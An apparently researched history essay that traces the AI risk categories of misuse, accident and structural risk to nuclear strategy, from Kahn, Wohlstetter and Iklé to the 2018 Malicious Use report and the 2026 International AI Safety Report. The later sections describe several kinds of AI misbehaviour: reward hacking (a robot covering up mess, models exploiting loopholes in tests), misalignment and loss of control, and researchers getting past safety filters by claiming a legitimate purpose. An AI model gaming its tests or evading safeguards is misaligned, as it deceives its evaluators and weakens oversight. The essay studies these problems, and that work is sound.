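# Accidents, Misuse and Structure: The Strategic-Studies Origins of Three Categories of AI Risk

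## The three categories and the strategists' own ways of sorting the causes of war

Researchers, companies and governments often divide the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) into accidents, misuse and structural risks. Scholars in strategic studies, the field that examines how states use and threaten military force, have sorted the causes of war since the early Cold War. Their schemes also distinguish wars that somebody wants from wars that nobody wants, so the AI categories will look familiar to anyone who has read about nuclear weapons. How much those categories owe to the older work is a historical question.

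The usual starting point for the threefold scheme is Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article published on 11 February 2019 in *Lawfare*, an American online publication on law and national security. Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They took misuse and accidents from the existing debate and added a perspective they called structural, which later writers turned into a category of its own. Misuse is harm from people who use an AI system for harmful ends. An accident is harm from an AI system behaving in ways its designers did not intend. Structural risk is harm that arises from the incentives and circumstances actors face, so changing one actor would barely change the danger.

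### The vocabulary of nuclear strategy

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to punish it. Donald Brennan, a mathematician who guest-edited Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue that became a handbook of the subject, thought the idea older than mankind. His examples were a skunk and a policeman on his beat. Nuclear deterrence is difficult because the forces needed for retaliation have to survive the attack they are meant to prevent. A first strike is an attack that opens a nuclear war, especially one aimed at the other side's nuclear forces. A second strike is retaliation with whatever forces survive. President Kennedy based his 1961 budget message on this distinction. In a passage that the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) reprinted, he said that enough American forces had to survive a first strike to inflict "unacceptable losses" on the attacker.

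Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, showed in the same issue of *Daedalus* how a powerful force could fail that test. American bombers stood on about fifty home bases. Kahn imagined the Soviet Union secretly acquiring 300 missiles and aiming six at each base, with each missile having one chance in two of working. A base would escape only if all six missiles failed, which has a probability of (1/2)⁶, or one in sixty-four. The chance that all fifty bases would be hit is therefore (63/64)⁵⁰, or about 46 per cent. (Kahn wrote "better than an even chance", which is slightly too high.) He distrusted such sums, since nobody can put a number on bad data or an intelligence leak, but he feared that a Soviet planner might trust them. This danger is why Albert Wohlstetter warned in his RAND essay, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, that deterrence "is not automatic". A state that owns the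 weapons must also protect them, with concrete, by moving them about or by hiding them in submarines.

Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first, even in a crisis. It fails when both sides' forces are vulnerable. John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010) reproduces a passage in which Kahn wrote that even a minor crisis or accident may then set off a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". The phrase is the economist Thomas Schelling's. Each government suspects that the other may attack, if only to forestall an attack it wrongly expects, so each has a reason to strike first. The case is disturbing because nobody need be making a mistake, and Kahn called it "a case of calculating correctly".

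The last term is anarchy, which in international relations means the lack of any authority above states to enforce their promises or rescue them, not disorder. Kahn (1962), in *Some Problems in the Near Future*, wrote of a "system of virtual anarchy" and hoped that small nuclear accidents might frighten nations into reforming it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make the same point without using the word, noting that countries, unlike companies, have no "overarching legitimate authority" to regulate them.

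### Kahn's two lists

Kahn published different lists of the ways a nuclear war could begin. The one in Daedalus has five headings, in what he guessed was their order of probability.

Kahn put accidental war first. The category covers false alarms, mechanical and human error, unauthorized behaviour, and chains of events in which one side mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. He thought all of these improbable, but ranked them first because the other routes to war seemed even less probable with careful governments on both sides. He still considered a risk of one in a hundred a year unsatisfactory if it continued indefinitely. At that rate, the chance of war reaches 50% after about 69 years. He added that many precautions against accidents could make war more likely by another route. Schelling objected more fundamentally to the category itself, arguing in Air & Space Forces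 Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that wars are caused by decisions rather than accidents.

The next cause is what Kahn called the rationality of irrationality, which he explained with Bertrand Russell's account of the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other along the white line of a road, and whoever swerves first loses. A driver who can show that he can no longer swerve will win, so it is rational to bind oneself. If both drivers do it, they crash. Two governments that bind themselves this way may end up fighting over an issue that neither thought worth a war.

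In war by calculation, a government concludes that fighting is the least bad of its choices. This category includes preventive war and war for world domination, which Kahn thought too risky for anyone but a Hitler. It also includes, less obviously, pre-emption out of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In escalation, a limited conflict grows until it triggers one of the other mechanisms. Kahn admitted that he could hardly give a plausible reason for this, since everyone has an interest in keeping control, "yet almost everyone considers that it can and perhaps will happen". Catalytic war, at the bottom of the list, is a war between two powers that a third party provokes. An ambitious state might hope to see stronger powers destroy each other, or a desperate one, such as an India losing a war to China in Kahn's example, might try to draw a protector into the war.

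The better-known list of four comes from Kahn's 1962 book *Thinking About the Unthinkable*. Wohlstetter summarizes its headings as inadvertent war, war as a result of miscalculation, calculated war and catalytic war. By inadvertent war Kahn meant roughly what he had called accidental war two years before. In the extract from the book that the Hudson Institute published, he traces the danger to misunderstood orders, lax discipline and unauthorized behaviour. Later writers used the term differently. The political scientist Robert Jervis, for example, applies it to wars that states' own security policies produce and that the states could have avoided without giving up their core values. Governments enter such wars by their own decisions, although neither side wanted war beforehand. Most of these wars would count as miscalculation in Kahn's 1962 scheme but would be spread across three headings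 in his 1960 scheme.

Kahn said that his five headings were neither exhaustive nor distinct, and one of his cases shows how they overlap. An American submarine accidentally fires missiles at the United States. The Soviet leaders see the explosions and decide that waiting is too dangerous, either because they do not know where the missiles came from or because they know the missiles were not Soviet but doubt that Washington will wait to find out whose they were. An accident triggers the crisis, the Soviet leaders calculate their response, and the advantage of striking first makes the situation dangerous.

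### Hawks, doves and owls

A quarter of a century later, three Harvard scholars, Graham Allison, Albert Carnesale and Joseph Nye, edited *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* (1985), the first book of a project on avoiding nuclear war. They complained that public debate had narrowed to the number and type of weapons. In *The Owls' Agenda for Avoiding Nuclear War* (1986), they pointed out that if both superpowers halved their arsenals, each would still have thousands of warheads and could destroy the other. They wanted to know what else affected the probability of war.

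The birds in the book's title stand for three views of what causes war. Hawks believe that war comes when a nation is too weak, and doves that it comes from provocation, according to *Trio Addresses Weapons Strategy*, The Harvard Crimson's report on the editors' presentation of the book. Owls worry about "loss of control and nonrational factors in history", a phrase Mann (1987) quotes from the book in *Hawks, Doves And Owls*. According to Kramnick's *How to Avoid a Nuclear War*, hawks would prevent war through strength, doves through arms control and accommodation, and owls through stronger organizations and better coordination.

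These are explanations of why wars start, and a single war could fit all three. For example, a weak state might arm in haste and frighten its rival, and then somebody might lose control in the crisis. The book has a separate scheme for kinds of event, which is much closer to Kahn's. Kirkus Reviews' *Hawks, Doves and Owls* (1985) lists the book's paths to war as surprise attack and pre-emption, accident, escalation, and catalytic war. Keller, in *Hawks, doves and owls*, counts five, presumably because escalation has one chapter for Europe and another for the Middle East.

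In the chapter on accidents, Paul Bracken of Yale shifts the owls' worry from faulty equipment to panic in a crisis. According to Mann, Bracken held that the chance of a "pure" accidental war had been considerable in the 1950s and had since fallen almost to zero, while the chance of a panicked first strike in a crisis had been rising since the mid-1970s. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books questioned the claim that accidental war had become so unlikely, citing Daniel Ford's *The Button*, a journalist's account of obsolete computers and vulnerable relay stations in the American command system. The reviewer concluded that if even half of Ford's account was true, the Harvard project had missed or skimped on some central questions.

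### Where the schemes match

| AI category | Nearest heading in Kahn | Nearest fear in *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Calculated war | Weakness (hawks) | Kahn's attacker is a government; the misuser may be anyone |
| Accident | Accidental war (1960), inadvertent war (1962) | Loss of control (owls) | Kahn includes deliberate acts by insiders; owls include panic and misjudgement |
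| Structural risk | None; reciprocal fear of surprise attack comes closest | None; provocation (doves) comes closest | Neither scheme treats structure as a separate cause |
| No counterpart | Catalytic war | None of the three, though the book has a chapter on it | The AI scheme has no place for a third party that sets two others fighting |

The two schemes match most closely in separating intended from unintended harm, but they differ on whose intention counts. Kahn took from the novel *Red Alert* the case of an incurably ill American general who decides, on his own authority, to destroy the Soviet Union. The attack is deliberate, but Kahn counts it as accidental war because the government did not intend or order it. The AI scheme goes by the user's intention, so a person who deliberately uses a working system for mass killing is a clear case of misuse.

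The categories also differ in range. Kahn and the Harvard editors were sorting the paths to one outcome, nuclear war, while the AI categories have to cover outcomes as different as a forged video and a car crash. Headings made for one purpose are unlikely to fit the other closely.

Structural risk has the weakest counterpart in the strategists' lists. The reciprocal fear of surprise attack resembles it, since the vulnerability of their forces drives two governments towards war even though both reason correctly and want peace. But Kahn files this fear under calculation, beside the aggressor who wants to rule the world. The doves' fear is a poor match because their remedy is largely for their own country to behave less provocatively. That puts the cause in a single actor's conduct, where a structural risk is not supposed to lie. Jervis offers a reason for this gap. Arms control analysts knew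 that some international systems might be more prone to war than others, but they studied the policies that states could change because nobody could alter the system. If the structural category has an ancestor in security thinking, it is probably in the theories of why states fight at all, not in these practical lists.

### What would count as evidence of descent

Similarities of this kind don't show that one scheme came from another. Anyone who sorts harms by intention will separate intended from unintended ones, as criminal lawyers did long before there were missiles. A citation or an author's own statement shows where an idea came from, and shared authors and institutions make borrowing likely.

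The evidence that one writer borrowed from another is stronger in some cases than in others. Kahn names Schelling as the source of the phrase about reciprocal fear, so that borrowing is certain. The Harvard book's paths to war closely resemble Kahn's 1960 headings. Henry Rowen, who wrote the book's chapter on catalytic war, took part in the May 1960 conference that discussed the draft papers for Daedalus, where Kahn's list appeared. A reasonable guess is that people like him passed the list on. Kahn also used the First World War to show how one country's defensive mobilization could set off another's, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railway timetables behind those mobilizations to show how a technology can do harm without misuse or malfunction. The parallel is striking, but it doesn't show that they drew on Kahn, because many historians and political scientists read 1914 this way.

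By the same test, the 2019 article gives mixed evidence at first reading. It mentions neither Kahn nor the Harvard editors. It does discuss second-strike forces and strategic stability, and one of its authors had earlier studied reputation and honour as motives for war, so its structural category probably draws on security thinking. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that people concerned with misuse look for lessons in other dual-use fields, such as biotechnology, and that people concerned with accidents look to machine learning scientists and engineers.

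## Deliberate attack and the misuse of AI

Deliberate attack and the misuse of AI both start with someone who intends harm, so misuse is an obvious place to look for a direct influence of strategic studies on the three AI categories. The classic account of deliberate military attack is Albert Wohlstetter's 1958 essay for RAND. The closest AI counterpart is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), which came out a year before Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article and shares an author with it.

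### An enemy who calculates

By 1958 most Western politicians and commentators believed that hydrogen bombs on both sides had made general war nearly impossible. Some repeated the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's image of two scorpions in a bottle. Wohlstetter objected that people who held this view were counting weapons that might not survive a first strike. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even with ten thousand missiles the Soviet Union would be mad to attack an America that had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving.

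Survival is also only one of six hurdles in the RAND essay. A retaliatory force has to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime. Once attacked, it has to survive, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past fighters and missiles, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered. Five half-megaton bombs might kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000, but it would take about sixty if the city had strong shelters, and might take more than a thousand if it had deep rock shelters. Weapons that do well at one hurdle often do badly at another. Submarines, for example, are hard to find but also hard to send orders to. Since a weapon must clear every hurdle, modest failure rates compound. A hypothetical weapon with an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles would complete its mission only about one time in three (0.8⁵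 ≈ 0.33).

The usual summary of deterrence is that an enemy attacks if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. Wohlstetter's version adds the cost of doing nothing. "Deterrence is a matter of comparative risks," he wrote, and the enemy compares the risk of striking with the risk of not striking. He used no symbols, but the reasoning fits on one line. Let *G* be what the attacker hopes to gain, *D* the damage that full retaliation would do, *p* the chance that retaliation gets through, and *W* what the attacker expects to lose by waiting. Attacking looks better than waiting if

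*G* − *pD* > −*W*, which is the same as *G* + *W* > *pD*.

A government that is losing a war on its borders, or fears that its rival is about to strike, has a large *W* and may attack even if it hopes to gain nothing. *D* is also finite. The Soviet Union lost more than twenty million people in the Second World War and recovered. The defender can raise *D* by buying more bombs, but if *p* is close to zero, *pD* stays close to zero. The defender also could not expect to buy safety through sheer numbers, because a squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years and a single missile costing about sixteen million might destroy it. The defender therefore has to raise *p* by keeping forces that can survive an attack and strike back.

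The argument depends on an enemy that can be identified, that calculates, and that has cities, forces or allies it cannot bear to lose and cannot hide. Wohlstetter had one adversary in mind, the Soviet Union, and he took it for granted that everyone would know who had attacked. His worries about the decision to retaliate were whether a warning was genuine and whether the order would get through. He wrote in the RAND essay that "a deterrent strategy is aimed at a rational enemy," and he warned that war might still come by accident.

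### The Oxford workshop and the 2018 report

The 2018 report grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. Participants heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics and then discussed possible attacks and defences. On the second day a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and feasible.

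Twenty-six people signed the final text. Most worked at universities, but others worked at OpenAI, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the computer security company Endgame. Paul Scharre and Gregory Allen came from the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington. Allan Dafoe, who wrote the *Lawfare* article with Zwetsloot a year later, also signed.

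Brundage and colleagues define malicious use "loosely", as practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". They judge harm from the victim's point of view, so the definition covers a government that uses AI to suppress dissent as well as a thief. They consider only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and they exclude indirect threats and threats that arise between actors who mean no harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a broader category, counting any unethical use as misuse and malicious use as the clearest case.

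*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) sorts attacks by the kind of security they threaten: digital, physical or political. Its main digital example is spear phishing, which means tricking one victim with a message written for that person. Spear phishing works better than mass mailing but takes skilled labour. Once a machine can do the research and the writing, a criminal can send tailored messages to many people. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already built a system that wrote tailored tweets and persuaded many people to click on a link.

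*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the threat to physical security with a fictional incident. A cleaning robot of the same make as a ministry's own robots follows them in from the car park, cleans the corridors until it recognizes the finance minister, and explodes. The police trace it to a shop in Potsdam, where the buyer paid cash, and find no further leads. Threats to political security include forged videos, personalized propaganda and automated surveillance. Across digital, physical and political security, the report forecasts that attacks will become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to attribute, and will exploit the weaknesses of AI systems themselves.

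Their four recommendations are modest by comparison. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take seriously that their work is dual-use, meaning it can serve harmful as well as beneficial ends, and let this influence what they work on. The field should adopt good practices from more experienced areas, such as computer security. More kinds of people, including national security experts, should join the discussion.

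### Threatening the attacker or withholding the means

Wohlstetter had to deter one known government, whereas Brundage and colleagues had to consider attackers ranging from a lone fraudster to an intelligence service. Nobody can identify most of these attackers before they act, and often not afterward either. Analysts could at least reason about what Soviet leaders would risk and for what, but people who misuse AI may want money, revenge, votes or obedient citizens. AI may also make them more willing to attack, because it lets them act anonymously and without seeing their victims.

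Nuclear strategists relied on threats of retaliation partly because they had nothing better. The Soviet Union already had the bomb, so nobody could withhold it, and Wohlstetter wrote in his RAND essay that he knew of no reliable way to save American cities from a surprise attack. The position is nearly reversed with AI. Punishment requires an identifiable culprit, but a company can keep a dangerous capability off the market without knowing which customers would have abused it.

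Much of the 2018 report is therefore about access. It suggests that researchers could assess the risks of a result before publishing it, as biologists and computer security specialists already do. Developers could keep a system on their own servers and let customers use it without handing over the code, an arrangement the report calls central access licensing. The provider could then limit the speed of use, which makes mass attacks harder, and ban harmful uses in its terms. The report also warns that governments tried export controls on cryptography and found them hard to apply. Like cryptography, AI consists largely of algorithms, runs on ordinary computers and has many legitimate uses.

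Punishment still has a place in thinking about misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list it among the measures that follow from the misuse perspective, which directs attention to a malicious individual's motivations, incentives or access. The 2018 report describes deterrence as one of several ways to reduce attacks on computers, but one that depends on identifying the attacker, which is notoriously difficult. Even a victim who identifies the attacker may keep quiet to protect an intelligence source, and some governments prefer not to punish what they may wish to do themselves.

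Strategists also speak of deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail. Secure software and good spam filters work partly this way. Withholding a model goes further, because it also stops people who cannot be deterred.

How well either remedy works depends on the attacker. Suppose a state wants to use AI to break into a rival's power grid. Restricting access will probably only delay it, since, as Brundage and colleagues concede, determined and well-funded actors can use espionage to obtain restricted code. A large state can also train its own models. Retaliation is at least possible, because a state has territory, trade and officials to lose. But *p* in the inequality above must now include the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and is willing to retaliate. That chance is probably too low to deter theft and spying, but it may be high enough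 to deter an attack that kills thousands, since the victim would investigate hard and accept some risk in responding.

Anonymous criminals are harder to deter than states, because heavier penalties do little if the police never catch anyone. The ten bombers would have done little for Rovere's America for much the same reason. Access controls are more promising, because a fraudster is much less likely than a state to build a model or steal one from a guarded company. The 2018 paper argued that careful disclosure of dangerous research, more secure systems and better-informed policymakers could probably reduce the risk from these less capable attackers.

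This advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that a trained system runs on. Attackers can then use the model offline, where nobody can watch them, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than a hundred experts helped prepare. Threats and refusals do little to stop an unknown person with a downloaded model, so the remaining option is to protect the targets.

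### Evidence of misuse up to the end of 2025

Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same idea of misuse as the 2018 paper. They drew on evidence published before December 2025, so their figures probably understate what models could do a year later.

The clearest evidence of harm to individuals concerns fake images and voices. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent said that someone had used AI to make intimate images of them without their consent. The true share could be higher, because people cannot report images they do not know about. By another estimate, 96 per cent of deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic videos, are pornographic. People are poor at detecting AI-generated content. In one study, people who had talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes mistook its text for human writing 77 per cent of the time, and in another, listeners mistook cloned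 voices for the real speaker in 80 per cent of cases. Warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that viewers recognized from 10.7 to only 21.6 per cent. Bengio and colleagues had to rely mostly on databases of reported incidents for fraud and extortion, which embarrassed victims often do not report.

Evidence on political manipulation comes mainly from experiments. In one, talking with an AI system shifted people's answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for talking with another person. Answering trivia questions is very different from voting, and real campaigns have to reach people who are not being paid to listen. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread.

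There is strong evidence that AI has skills useful for cyberattacks, but weaker evidence that it has increased the damage they cause. In a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real software. Defenders need the same skill, so the figure alone does not show who benefits. In a more direct case from November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Identity-based attacks, such as those using stolen logins, rose by 32 per cent in the first half of 2025, but Bengio and colleagues warn that better detection could explain part of such increases. Investigators may not know who carried out an attack, and they often cannot tell whether AI made the difference.

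The evidence on biological weapons concerns what models could help people do, not attacks that have happened. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Trials comparing people using AI with people using only the internet gave mixed results. Earlier trials found little or no effect, but they were small and more capable models soon followed. A later trial, using models without the relevant safeguards, found that AI helped substantially. However, the participants worked on harmless substitute tasks, and making a real weapon also requires equipment, regulated materials and practical skill.

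According to the same report, makers of the leading general-purpose models had trained them to refuse dangerous requests and added filters, although researchers still got past some filters by claiming a legitimate purpose. Specialized biology tools were far more open. One study of 375 such tools found that only 3 per cent had any safeguards. Another judged that 23 per cent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of that group were fully open source. Denial of access looked like the most promising policy against less capable attackers, but it was missing from many of the tools where it might matter. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues also discuss screening orders for synthetic DNA, a physical ingredient that software cannot supply.

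### How much came from strategic studies

Little of the misuse category seems to come from deterrence theory. The methods in the 2018 report come mostly from computer security and other dual-use fields. Responsible disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker before telling the public, is standard practice in computer security. Brundage and colleagues also looked to biology for ways to review dangerous research before publication. They cited a model of healthy debate there, the dispute over making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. This closely fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's remark that misuse analysts learn from biotechnology.

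The 2018 report does not cite Kahn or Schelling. Its discussion of deterring attackers cites Thomas Rid and Martin Libicki, who write about conflict in cyberspace. Some deterrence theory probably reached the report through their work, in a form that already treated attribution as the main difficulty. The report discusses nuclear technology as one of several dual-use technologies, and it points to the monitoring of fissile material as a precedent for monitoring the computer hardware and other inputs that AI needs. If the report drew anything from nuclear policy, it drew on efforts to limit the spread of bomb material rather than on the threat of retaliation.

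The defence scholars among the authors do not change this picture much. The report cites their work on the dangers of autonomous weapons and on what AI policy could learn from earlier dual-use technologies. Their knowledge of weapons and of how governments have controlled them belongs to security studies in a broad sense. The link from the 2018 report to the 2019 article is much firmer. Dafoe worked on both, and he and Zwetsloot thank four of his earlier co-authors, including Brundage, for contributing to their ideas.

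In the RAND essay, Wohlstetter mocked "Western-preferred Soviet strategies", plans that assumed the enemy would attack in whatever way suited the defender. Brundage and colleagues show a similar concern when they urge AI developers to make extensive use of red teams, groups of experts who attack their own organization's systems to find the weak points before an enemy does. They describe this as common in both cybersecurity and military practice, so it may have a military ancestor. But anyone who defends a computer network against intruders has reason to learn the same lesson without studying military strategy.

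## Accidental and unauthorized use of weapons, and accidents with AI

Wohlstetter warned in 1958 that deterrence would not stop a war that began by accident. In October of that year, his RAND colleague Fred Iklé studied a narrower danger, an American bomb exploding without an order. Iklé (1958), in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, proposed locks on the weapons and more sensors to keep a warhead from firing in the wrong circumstances. Accidental and unauthorized detonation are different problems, and the AI category of accidents mostly covers the accidental kind.

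Iklé, a Swiss-born sociologist, had done his doctoral research in Dresden and Nagasaki, according to Plunkett Lake Press' *Fred Charles Iklé*. He later wrote, in a recollection reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, that American nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon. Deterrence, he added, "cannot prevent an accident or dissuade a madman". His study recommended coded locks and two people at every critical control.

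### A fault and a forbidden act

An accidental detonation results from a technical fault or human error, while an unauthorized one happens when someone with access to the weapon deliberately fires it without permission. American officials often grouped the two. The Department of Defense defined a nuclear weapon accident to include any "accidental or unauthorized launching, firing, or use" that could create a risk of war, and Kahn put both under accidental war. Grouping them makes sense in an accident report, since the explosion is the same size either way, but it is a poor guide to prevention because the causes differ.

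Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) distinguishes accidental from unauthorized use. Sandia managed one of the American weapons laboratories, and its engineers had a new reason to worry about accidents. In the late 1940s the military stored bombs with the nuclear capsule separate, but by 1961 it had complete, sealed weapons on bombers and missiles that crews could launch within minutes. The National Security Archive, which published the declassified report, points out that an accident with a sealed weapon could scatter plutonium even without a nuclear explosion. The Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) describes a fire in January 1958 that burned a B-47 bomber at an air base in Morocco and melted the plutonium in its weapon into the runway.

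Sandia's engineers listed four hazards: equipment failing spontaneously, equipment failing because of outside conditions such as a fire or crash, people making mistakes, and people deliberately setting off a weapon without authority. To guard against the first two, they made detonation depend on several unlikely events. For example, a battery might store energy at 28 volts while the detonators needed a far higher voltage, so an ordinary stray current would not fire them. An acceleration switch would close only under forces like those of a real flight.

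Suppose two such conditions each arise wrongly in one crash in a thousand. If they are independent, both arise in one crash in a million. But a bad crash brings shock, crushing and fire together, which may defeat both safeguards at once. For severe accidents, the engineers therefore preferred parts that disable themselves or drain away their energy when something abnormal happens. They also worried about "sneak circuits", in which parts that are each safe interact to produce an unsafe condition. It was hard for any single group to understand a whole weapon system well enough to spot them.

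These measures do much less against someone who wants to detonate the weapon. An acceleration switch won't stop a crew from dropping a bomb on a city, because the bomb makes the flight that the switch is designed to detect. Sandia's engineers considered psychotic crew members, saboteurs and allied troops who might seize American weapons, but also loyal crews who acted on faulty local intelligence or misread a nearby nuclear accident. To prevent unauthorized use, a coded switch inside the warhead keeps a critical circuit disconnected until someone with authority sends the code. In a missile, the same system could also destroy the weapon soon after an unauthorized launch. The lock may also stop some stray currents, but it does not protect the weapon from fire.

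The two-man rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon, helps against both accidents and unauthorized use. A second person can notice a mistake or refuse to take part in a crime. Sandia's engineers listed the rule among the safeguards against error, while the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* describes it as protection against a single deranged officer. The rule fails if the two people agree, or if one overpowers the other. American Jupiter missiles in Italy needed a key that an American officer held, and in 1961 Congressman Chet Holifield objected that the Italians could hit him with a blackjack and take it. If the missiles had instead needed a code that the officer did not know, the Italians could not have obtained it by attacking him.

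A lock can also stop a weapon from firing when the president has ordered it to, which in Wohlstetter's terms makes it one more hurdle for a retaliatory force to clear. Kennedy's order of June 1962, which The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists as Memorandum No. 160, covered only weapons for NATO. According to the journalist Eric Schlosser, in Common Dreams' *Almost Everything Dr Strangelove Was True* (2014), most of those weapons had locks by the mid-1960s, but the Air Force and Navy kept locks off the weapons in their sole custody for years. They argued that the code might not arrive in an emergency and that saboteurs might exploit the locks. Sandia's engineers, who favoured coded switches, had given a similar warning about enemy action.

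Weaver notes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that no accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation has ever happened, although there have been many accidents and close calls. This record is reassuring, but we cannot tell from it how much is due to safeguards and how much to luck.

### When the order is genuine

Sensors and locks do not prevent a war that leaders order. On 24 November 1961, an electronic fault in the American warning system sent bombers to their runways. Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War* reprints a newspaper report in which the head of Strategic Air Command explained that only the president could start a missile countdown. The commander had not alerted the president because he suspected a signal failure. If he had believed the signal, he would have reported an attack to the White House. If the president had then retaliated, he would have sent valid codes, and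 the locks would have opened as designed.

A war that starts because leaders act on a false alarm is closer to inadvertent war in Jervis's sense. Better equipment would make false alarms rarer, but the danger also depends on how quickly leaders feel they must act. Schelling's remedy, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, was a force that could survive an attack and so did not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

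Iklé encountered the same distinction again in 1975, when he headed the American arms control agency. At a National Security Council meeting, he called a policy of launching missiles on warning of an attack "accident prone" and "dangerous". Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, suggested that command arrangements could ensure that no missile was launched without presidential authority. Such arrangements would prevent an unauthorized launch, but not one that a president authorized because of a false radar warning, which is probably the larger risk of such a policy.

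### The office cleaning robot

The idea of an accident in machine learning comes from a different literature. In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to shift public discussion of AI accidents from superintelligent machines to problems that people could already study by experiment. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from bad design once a system is in use. It also gave a slightly longer definition, in which a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results.

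"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its problems by where the design goes wrong and illustrates each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot learns by reinforcement, which means it tries things and receives a numerical reward. Its objective function is the formula for what it should maximize.

First, the designer may write down the wrong objective, which can cause negative side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything else in the room that the robot might damage. A more general fix is to penalize any change, using a measure *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) of the distance between the present state of the room and its state at the start. But then the robot has a reason to stop people from changing anything. The designer can avoid this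 by comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box.

Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing empowerment, a measure in bits of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. This fails because empowerment doesn't measure how large the agent's effects are. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes offers two choices, pressing it or not, so it counts as only log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

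The other result of a wrong objective is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera or cover the mess with something opaque.

In a second group of cases, the designer knows what the system should do but cannot practically check its behaviour often. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones. It could settle doubtful cases by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask about every object on the floor. Amodei and colleagues used the term "scalable oversight" for the task of getting good behaviour with such limited checking.

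Finally, the learning may go wrong even when the objective is right. Safe exploration concerns the experiments a system makes while it learns. A robot can usefully try different ways of mopping, but it should not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet. Distributional shift means that conditions in use differ from those in training, as when a robot trained in offices works in a factory. The system may then fail without any sign that its results are unreliable. In 2016, speech recognition systems already made more mistakes on noisy recordings or unfamiliar accents, and usually assigned those mistakes too much confidence.

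All five problems concern what the designer failed to specify, check or teach. Amodei and colleagues treated harm from hostile people as a separate subject, which they divided in a footnote into security and abuse. Security covers attacks on an AI system, such as fooling a face recognition program, and abuse covers attacks made with one. Their category of AI accidents therefore excludes unauthorized acts by people, which Kahn and the Department of Defense had grouped with accidents.

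### Malfunctions in 2026

When the 2016 paper was written, researchers were thinking mainly of game-playing programs and robots with hand-written reward functions. Writing ten years later about general-purpose models, Bengio and colleagues use the term "malfunctions" and divide these into reliability challenges and loss of control.

An AI system is reliable to the extent that it works as its developer or user intends. Failures include invented precedents in legal briefs, faulty computer code and bad medical advice. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions. Agents, which act on a user's behalf, leave people less time to catch errors. Groups of agents can also pass errors to one another, or fail together because they run on the same model. Bengio and colleagues found that systems had become more reliable during 2025, although no combination of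 methods gave the assurance that critical uses require.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. It becomes more likely if systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue ends, or use means, that their developers did not intend. Some forms of misalignment are older problems with new names. A misspecified goal, for example, is what was called a wrong objective in 2016. Goal misgeneralization is a failure of learning. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Reward hacking has become a practical problem for evaluators, because models find loopholes in the tests meant to measure them.

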